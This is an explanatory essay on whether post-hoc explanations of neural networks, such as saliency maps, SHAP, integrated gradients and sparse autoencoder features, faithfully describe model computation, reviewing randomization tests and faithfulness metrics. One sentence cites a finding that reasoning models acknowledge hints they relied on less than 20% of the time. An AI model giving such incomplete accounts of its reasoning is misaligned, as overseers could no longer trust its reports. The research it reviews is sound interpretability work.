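# Are post-hoc explanations of neural networks faithful to what the model computes?

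## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, made by a method that played no part in producing that output. Researchers developed such methods because neural networks, the models behind most modern AI, can label an image or score a loan application well without giving reasons that people can read. A post-hoc method offers a doctor or lender reasons, usually as a list or picture of the parts of the input that mattered. Researchers have disputed for most of a decade whether that list or picture describes what the network computes.

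### Why the weights explain so little

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies pixel values by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a function to the sum, often the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer gives one score per label, such as "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

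Anyone with access to the network can print its weights. For a linear model, which has one layer of weights and no ReLU, that is nearly explanation enough. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. One weight multiplies age, the other multiplies schooling, and a reader can see what each does. (Comparing the two takes some care: counting schooling in months would shrink its weight twelvefold and leave every prediction unchanged.)

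A weight in the middle of a deep network can't be read this way. It multiplies a number that already mixes many pixels, and the effect of the product depends on which later ReLUs output zero for this image. None of the millions of weights corresponds to "muzzle". A person could follow every step of the calculation that produces "dog" and still not have a reason in terms of muzzles or ears.

### Attribution methods and their formulas

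Most of the dispute concerns feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. For an image, the numbers form a saliency map, a picture of which pixels mattered. Below, f(x) is the model's score for one label on the input x.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near each image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The paper's saliency map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of the gradient across the colour channels.

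The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no importance, even though setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A second common method, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the input entry by entry (x ⊙ ∂f/∂x). It often makes sharper pictures, but it also gives zero here.

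Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the repair. The user picks a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example with b = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. But they depend a good deal on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, since xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, even if the network depends on that pixel being dark.

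*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts with the model's average output, as if no feature of the case were known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The amount depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of an unknown feature, only this division meets three reasonable conditions. The proof does not determine which definition to use, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

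All four methods are easy to work out for a linear model f(x) = w·x. The gradient is w everywhere, and gradient times input is w ⊙ x. For integrated gradients, the average gradient along the path is also w, so the attribution is (x − b) ⊙ w. Its entries sum to w·x − w·b, the change in output, as the method requires. If the features are independent, SHAP gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which matches integrated gradients when the baseline is the average input.

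*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to an investment example. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000. For the SHAP row below, suppose also that the average investor puts $100,000 into the first and nothing into the second.

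| Method | First investment | Second investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| SHAP | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

All of these rows are correct. The gradient shows where the next dollar would earn most, gradient times input shows where the predicted capital comes from, and SHAP shows why this investor's prediction differs from the average one. A reader who sees them labeled only as "importance scores" could easily confuse them.

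With a zero baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients always agree on such a linear model. When features interact, the two methods can differ, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Gradient times input gives each feature 1, which adds up to twice the output. Even with a fixed baseline, there is still a choice between methods that disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the game-theoretic average splits it equally. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result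 to the other.

### Faithful, plausible and merely predictive

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrives at its output. It is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, which they thought was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but inaccurate explanation of how the model reached it.

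An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they could use the highlights to tell whether the answer was right. A user study could therefore show a real benefit from highlights that have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

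An explanation can also match the model's predictions and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and it outputs A and ignores B. If B equals A in every case in the data, the explanation "the output is B" predicts every output correctly. It is still unfaithful, because changing B alone never changes the output. The input A = 1, B = 0 would reveal the error, since the model outputs 1 where the explanation predicts 0. But that input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on, so checking the explanation against the data will not reveal the error.

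Widely used methods can make this error. Suppose both inputs are 1 in half the cases, and we apply SHAP to one of those cases. The expected output starts at ½. Revealing A first raises it to 1, and B then adds nothing. Revealing B first also raises it to 1, because B always equals A in the data. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ¼, even though the model ignores B. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) constructed a similar case in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and warned that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature the rules forbid. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that the problem is general. Two models that agree on all the data get identical values from this version of SHAP, so the values cannot show which feature either model reads.

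Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. It correctly gives A the full ½ and B nothing, but to do so it has to run the model on inputs such as A = 1, B = 0. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two versions using health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, such as age and blood pressure, but not body mass index. The version that respects correlations in the data still gave body mass index some of the credit, while the other version gave it none.

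Chen and colleagues do not regard the first result as an error. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that respects correlations identified more of those 40 genes, which is what a biologist would want. For loan applicants the other version worked much better, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more. Only the applicant needs a faithful explanation, since the biologist is using the model to learn about the world rather than about the model itself.

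Even an attribution that gets A and B right describes less than the phrase "how the model arrives at its output" might suggest. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. An attribution that meets this requirement can faithfully show which inputs the output depends on, but not how the network computes the output from them.

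### Why there is usually no correct answer to check against

Explanations are hard to test because nobody has the right explanation to compare them with. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to supply it would not need a method to produce it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) concedes the same point for images.

The obvious tests of faithfulness rely on human expectations. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object locations, and it is evidence that the maps tend to fall on objects, but it is weaker evidence about what the network uses. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients marks both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf beneath it. The network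 may well rely on the leaf, and if it does, a test that rewards only pixels on the butterfly would penalise an accurate map.

One could instead delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the score drops. But the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a badly behaved model, a bad attribution method, and a side effect of altering the image, so they argued from axioms such as completeness.

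Researchers can avoid the problem by building a model whose workings they already know, like the one that reads only A, but a method that succeeds there may not succeed on a large network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead tries to make the definition of faithfulness checkable. It calls an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and if training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The second condition is hard to meet for a model that is already trained. In the A and B example, the model never saw the one alteration that would settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies and so must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

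The same question applies to the reasoning that language models write out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they acknowledge it less than 20% of the time.

### What policymakers heard in 2021

Rudner and Toner's March 2021 brief is the third in a CSET series on AI safety. The series overview sorts safety problems into robustness (a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), specification (its behaviour matches its designer's intentions) and assurance (human operators can analyse and understand it). In this scheme, interpretability is a means to assurance. The brief also gives a legal reason to want interpretability, since a rejected job candidate who sues, or a bank customer with a low credit limit, needs some way to find out how the decision was made.

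Rudner and Toner describe saliency maps with confidence. They write that if a model labels a photograph of a German Shepherd as a dog, a map may highlight features that dogs have and cats lack, such as a large muzzle, and so show the operator which part of the image prompted the label. From Simonyan and colleagues' maps, they conclude that the network focuses on the dog in one picture and identifies a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. Both readings assume that the maps are faithful. The limits they go on to describe mostly concern what a map leaves out, since it offers one angle on the system and does not help anyone see what would have led to a different outcome.

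Their overall judgement is more cautious. They write that insights from existing methods are "fallible", need human supervision, and cover only a few kinds of application. They doubt that truly interpretable deep networks are close, if they are possible at all. Meanwhile, they advise readers to "stick with simpler, more inherently interpretable models whenever possible", citing Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned a year before this paper that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had made that claim about attention, the part of a language model that weighs some words more heavily than others, but later work cast doubt on whether attention weights are faithful explanations.

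*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps change when one scrambles what the network has learned. This was the most direct evidence then available on whether the maps are faithful. The brief cites the paper in an endnote, as one of its four sources on the maps, but does not report the results. A policymaker who read only the main text would not have learned of this evidence.

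## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers destroys its ability to recognize birds. If the saliency map for a photograph of a bird stays the same, the map was not describing anything the network had learned about birds. Adebayo and colleagues based their randomization tests on this reasoning. The tests compare two maps that ought to differ, so they can be run without knowing what a correct map looks like.

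They tested the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, along with several methods designed for images:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps.
- Guided Backpropagation works backwards from the label's score to the pixels, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU. Its maps look much cleaner than plain gradients.
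- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose units respond to patterns in different parts of the image. It weights each pattern by its average gradient and adds up the results into a coarse heat map.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

### Scrambling the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adebayo and colleagues gave random weights to the block of layers nearest the output and recomputed the maps. They then randomised the next block down as well, and continued until all 17 blocks had random weights. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged, to see which layers each map depended on. They repeated the tests on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of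 clothing).

At each step they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation, which measures how closely the two maps agree on the order of pixels by importance. It ranges from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. They calculated it once with signed values, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.

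The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the learned weights were scrambled, so these methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every block was scrambled, for every network and dataset tested.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as it did for the plain gradient. But the unsigned correlation and the structural similarity stayed high. A viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks were randomized, and could not have told from the picture alone that the network had lost much of its training.

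### Shuffling the labels

The other test uses a network that has learned something useless, rather than one with random weights that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do so by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

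The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the shape of the digit remained. The paper points out that if a map of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

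### Why the shape survives

A linear model with four inputs shows why multiplying by the input has this effect. Let the input be x = (1, 0, 1, 0), where 1 represents a white pixel and 0 a black one.

| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights themselves) | (2, −1, 0.5, 3) | (−1, 2, −2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0, 0.5, 0) | (−1, 0, −2, 0) |

The random weights flip the sign at both white pixels and change which of them matters more, but the zeros stay in place. The rank correlation between the two products is −0.78 with signs and 0.78 with absolute values. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages zero, while the unsigned correlation stays positive. For a digit on a black background, the product's nonzero pixels trace the digit whatever the weights are.

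The zero attributions are correct, because a black pixel adds nothing to this model's output whatever the weights are. But it would be a mistake to read the shape of the digit as something the network had found. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if the attributions keep their signs (recounted in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). This is a good defence of the attribution values, but it does not help someone looking at an unsigned map.

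Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication matters. They left it out of integrated gradients and scrambled an Inception network again. The maps' structural similarity to the originals was almost half what it had been with the multiplication, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer on. For a language model that classifies film reviews, the attributions were sensitive to scrambling with or without the multiplication. Such a model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the attributions for those numbers largely cancel when they are added up to score the word. The worry about integrated gradients therefore applies mainly to images.

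### The likeness to an edge detector

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. Of the methods they tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output.

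"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how edges can appear in a saliency map without the network having learned anything, using one small filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The same thing happens along a single row of pixels. Suppose the brightness steps from 1 to 5, and the filter multiplies each pixel by −3 and its two neighbours by 2. In the flat stretches the filter's output is positive, so the ReLU passes it unchanged and the gradient at each pixel is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the first bright pixel the filter's output is 2 − 15 + 10 = −3, so the ReLU outputs zero. The gradient along the row is therefore 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1. Another filter would give different numbers, but any change in the gradient would still be at the step.

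In this tiny network, even the plain gradient map shows edges, although the method passed the test on Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar happens in deep networks. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018), in which Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions, even with random weights. A viewer may mistake a bird's outline in the map for the network's reason for answering "bird", because the outline would be a plausible reason.

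### Were the images too simple?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld) disputes the conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the model. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network with scrambled weights may well respond mostly to the digit, as the trained network does. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks, and the similarity between the maps would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem because they usually show one centred object.

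They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On ordinary digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
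- They put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. After training, the maps marked only the espresso. Before training on this task, they marked both.

Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient in all of these, which refutes the claim that its maps cannot respond to what a network has learned. However, the evidence is example pictures rather than similarity scores, and it doesn't change the result on ordinary photographs, where the method gave nearly the same map for a trained network and for one that recognised nothing. Someone debugging a network on such photographs still couldn't rely on it.

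### Noise passes, and scrambled networks keep some of their behaviour

Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule methods out. Other researchers also used them to rank methods, treating a lower similarity score as a sign of a better method. Binder and colleagues show why this doesn't work.

One problem is noise. The structural similarity of two patches A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

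where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, for patches with given averages and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A "method" that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may account for some of their success on the test.

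They also argue that scrambling the upper layers preserves some of the network's behavior. Suppose the lower layers, which are still trained, don't respond to a patch of lake behind a fisherman. Then the layers above can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank in both cases. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights rarely reverse their order. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the theorem in the paper gives the weak group at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

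Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a faithful map should have changed little.

This is a good reason not to require a completely new map after partial scrambling. It is a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps changed little even after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled every block. But Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which blurs the patches a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. A method can apparently be poor at showing whether a network has learned anything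 and still be good at locating the regions that a trained network's predictions depend on.

### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), intended to fix these problems. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. It also scrambles the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers feed the random ones above.

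The gradient methods did worse after this averaging, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging removed most of the noise, then noise explains only about a tenth of the gap.

Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity score with a measure of complexity. It scrambles the whole network once and measures how much the entropy of the map's values increases. A map of pure noise shows no increase, because it is equally complex before and after. The test assumes that scrambling a network should make its map more complex. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as a random map after scrambling.

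None of the critics rejects the original reasoning. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a method's maps change when the network's weights are randomized, and I think "no" is the more useful answer. If the maps don't change for the network and images at hand, the method is unfit for debugging that network. It may still be useful to someone who only wants to know about the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues allow.

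Passing the randomization test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Noise passes, and so would the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations in the data, because scrambling the model changes its values. Yet this version gives credit to feature B in a model that uses only feature A, if the two are correlated.

Passing the weight-scrambling test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but researchers still read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the original version of the test on a new image classifier and finds low similarity, measured by unsigned rank correlation, between the maps before and after scrambling. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

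### The same check on sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on language models explains internal features rather than pixels. At each layer, a language model represents a word by a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with most of the z's equal to zero

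The encoder determines which features are active and how strongly (the z's), and the decoder stores their directions (the d's). Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then label each feature with a concept, such as "legal terminology", by looking at the texts that activate it.

The closest parallel to the 2018 weight test is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which trains sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of autoencoders fitted to trained models.

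In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (first released in February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines. The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

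The best baselines came close to the trained versions. On interpretability, where a language model uses a feature's description to guess which texts activate it, the baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained versions. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which predicts a concept such as a person's profession from a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which changes feature values so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs that Parisians speak French.

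No single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for one common design on the model Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing. Across two language models and three layers, the trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

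The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the freedom to move away from the random start.

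They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether the dictionaries had found those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

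A near-tie can also mean that the measure is too coarse. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran the standard tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For single-feature probing, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. The measure still has some value, because probing scores did tend to rise with the quality of the autoencoder on artificial data with known features. *SAE-Audit* (November 2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, found that trained features scored higher than an equal number of fully random directions.

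Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each measure separately.

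## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

A randomization test can rule out a method, but it doesn't measure how well an explanation describes a particular output. To measure that, researchers usually alter the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. They do this in many ways, and the results often conflict.

### Three measures

Let s(x) be the model's score for the label it chose on input x. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three widely used measures. Infidelity applies to an attribution φ, written as a list of numbers. Subtracting a perturbation I from the input should lower the score by φ·I if the attribution is right, and infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

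infidelity(φ) = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The other two apply to a set R of features, such as the highlighted words in a sentence or the top few features of an attribution:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good explanation has low infidelity, low sufficiency (R alone nearly supports the prediction) and high comprehensiveness (the prediction suffers without R).

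Suppose a model scores 0.9 on features a, b and c together, 0.5 on a alone, 0.2 on c alone, 0.5 on a and b, and 0.8 on b and c. Two explanations each name one feature:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| {c} | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

Feature a alone preserves much of the model's output, but removing it changes little because b and c together preserve nearly as much. Feature c alone preserves little of the output, but removing it lowers the output a lot. So {a} scores better on sufficiency and {c} scores better on comprehensiveness. There is no reason to expect the two measures to agree, since the comprehensiveness of R is by definition the sufficiency of everything outside R.

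Infidelity can conflict with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a model scores 20 on an input with four features, and deleting each one alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An attribution with those values has zero infidelity when the perturbations are single deletions. Yet the two features it ranks last do better than the two it ranks first on sufficiency (14 against 19, where lower is better) and comprehensiveness (19 against 14, where higher is better). The last two features can substitute for each other, so deleting either one lowers the score by at most 2, but deleting both lowers it by 19.

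Such conflicts also occur in practice. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite a 2024 study that applied LIME to four sizes of the same language model. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Explanations of the larger models scored as more faithful on other measures, but not on comprehensiveness.

For images, researchers often delete pixels in order of importance and record how fast the model's score falls, or restore them in that order to a blank or blurred image and record how fast it recovers. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warns that the result can change with the replacement colour, the size of the regions or the order of deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore scores each method under two kinds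 of perturbation. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual measures can penalise a method for how much information it removes, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

### Deleted pixels and unfamiliar images

Researchers have to paint over or blur a pixel to "delete" it, so the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike the model's training images.

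Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the degraded ones, but a new network trained on the degraded photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

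Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), separates this effect from the loss of information. It replaces the pixels that a method's maps rank highest in every training and test image, in fractions from 10% to 90%, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the method has found pixels that carried information about the label. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three photograph collections, training five networks for each setting.

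The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. All three had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of maps computed from noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps.

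Retraining removes much of the mismatch between training and test images, but the new network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. The earlier model uses A and ignores B, which always equals A in the data, so a faithful attribution highlights A. If someone removes A and retrains, the new model can use B and lose no accuracy, so ROAR rates this attribution no higher than one that highlights B. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features, but argue that when accuracy does fall, the original model very likely used the removed inputs. They also remove different fractions of the features, which can reveal that some are redundant but can't show which of them the original model used.

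ROAR scores can improve even when an attribution map loses information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses nothing from the network, so it can't add information about it. Yet blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such side effects.

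The shape of the deleted area seems to be responsible. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Surrounding pixels can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

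A model trained from the start to handle missing inputs would not need retraining, but its builders would have to plan for that.

### Choosing a measure for a use

Shanklin and colleagues doubt that more precise measurement would settle these conflicts. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete concept because it requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but doesn't specify what the explanation claims. Highlighting a phrase could mean that the prediction depends on the phrase, or that the phrase alone would support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, so the two measures can disagree even when both are accurate.

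Eight measures of faithfulness can be written in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. All eight judge an explanation by the model's behaviour, but they differ in what they take the explanation to claim about that behaviour. Their agreement is not very surprising, because the form admits only measures based on the model's scores. It excludes ROAR, which changes the model, and any view that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation.

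If the concept of faithfulness is incomplete, whoever picks a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. When US lenders refuse credit, for example, they must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in scores among the factors using a version of the Shapley value, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

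The choice of reference depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, and one official example compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference near the threshold. The bank's illustration used a stronger reference, at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

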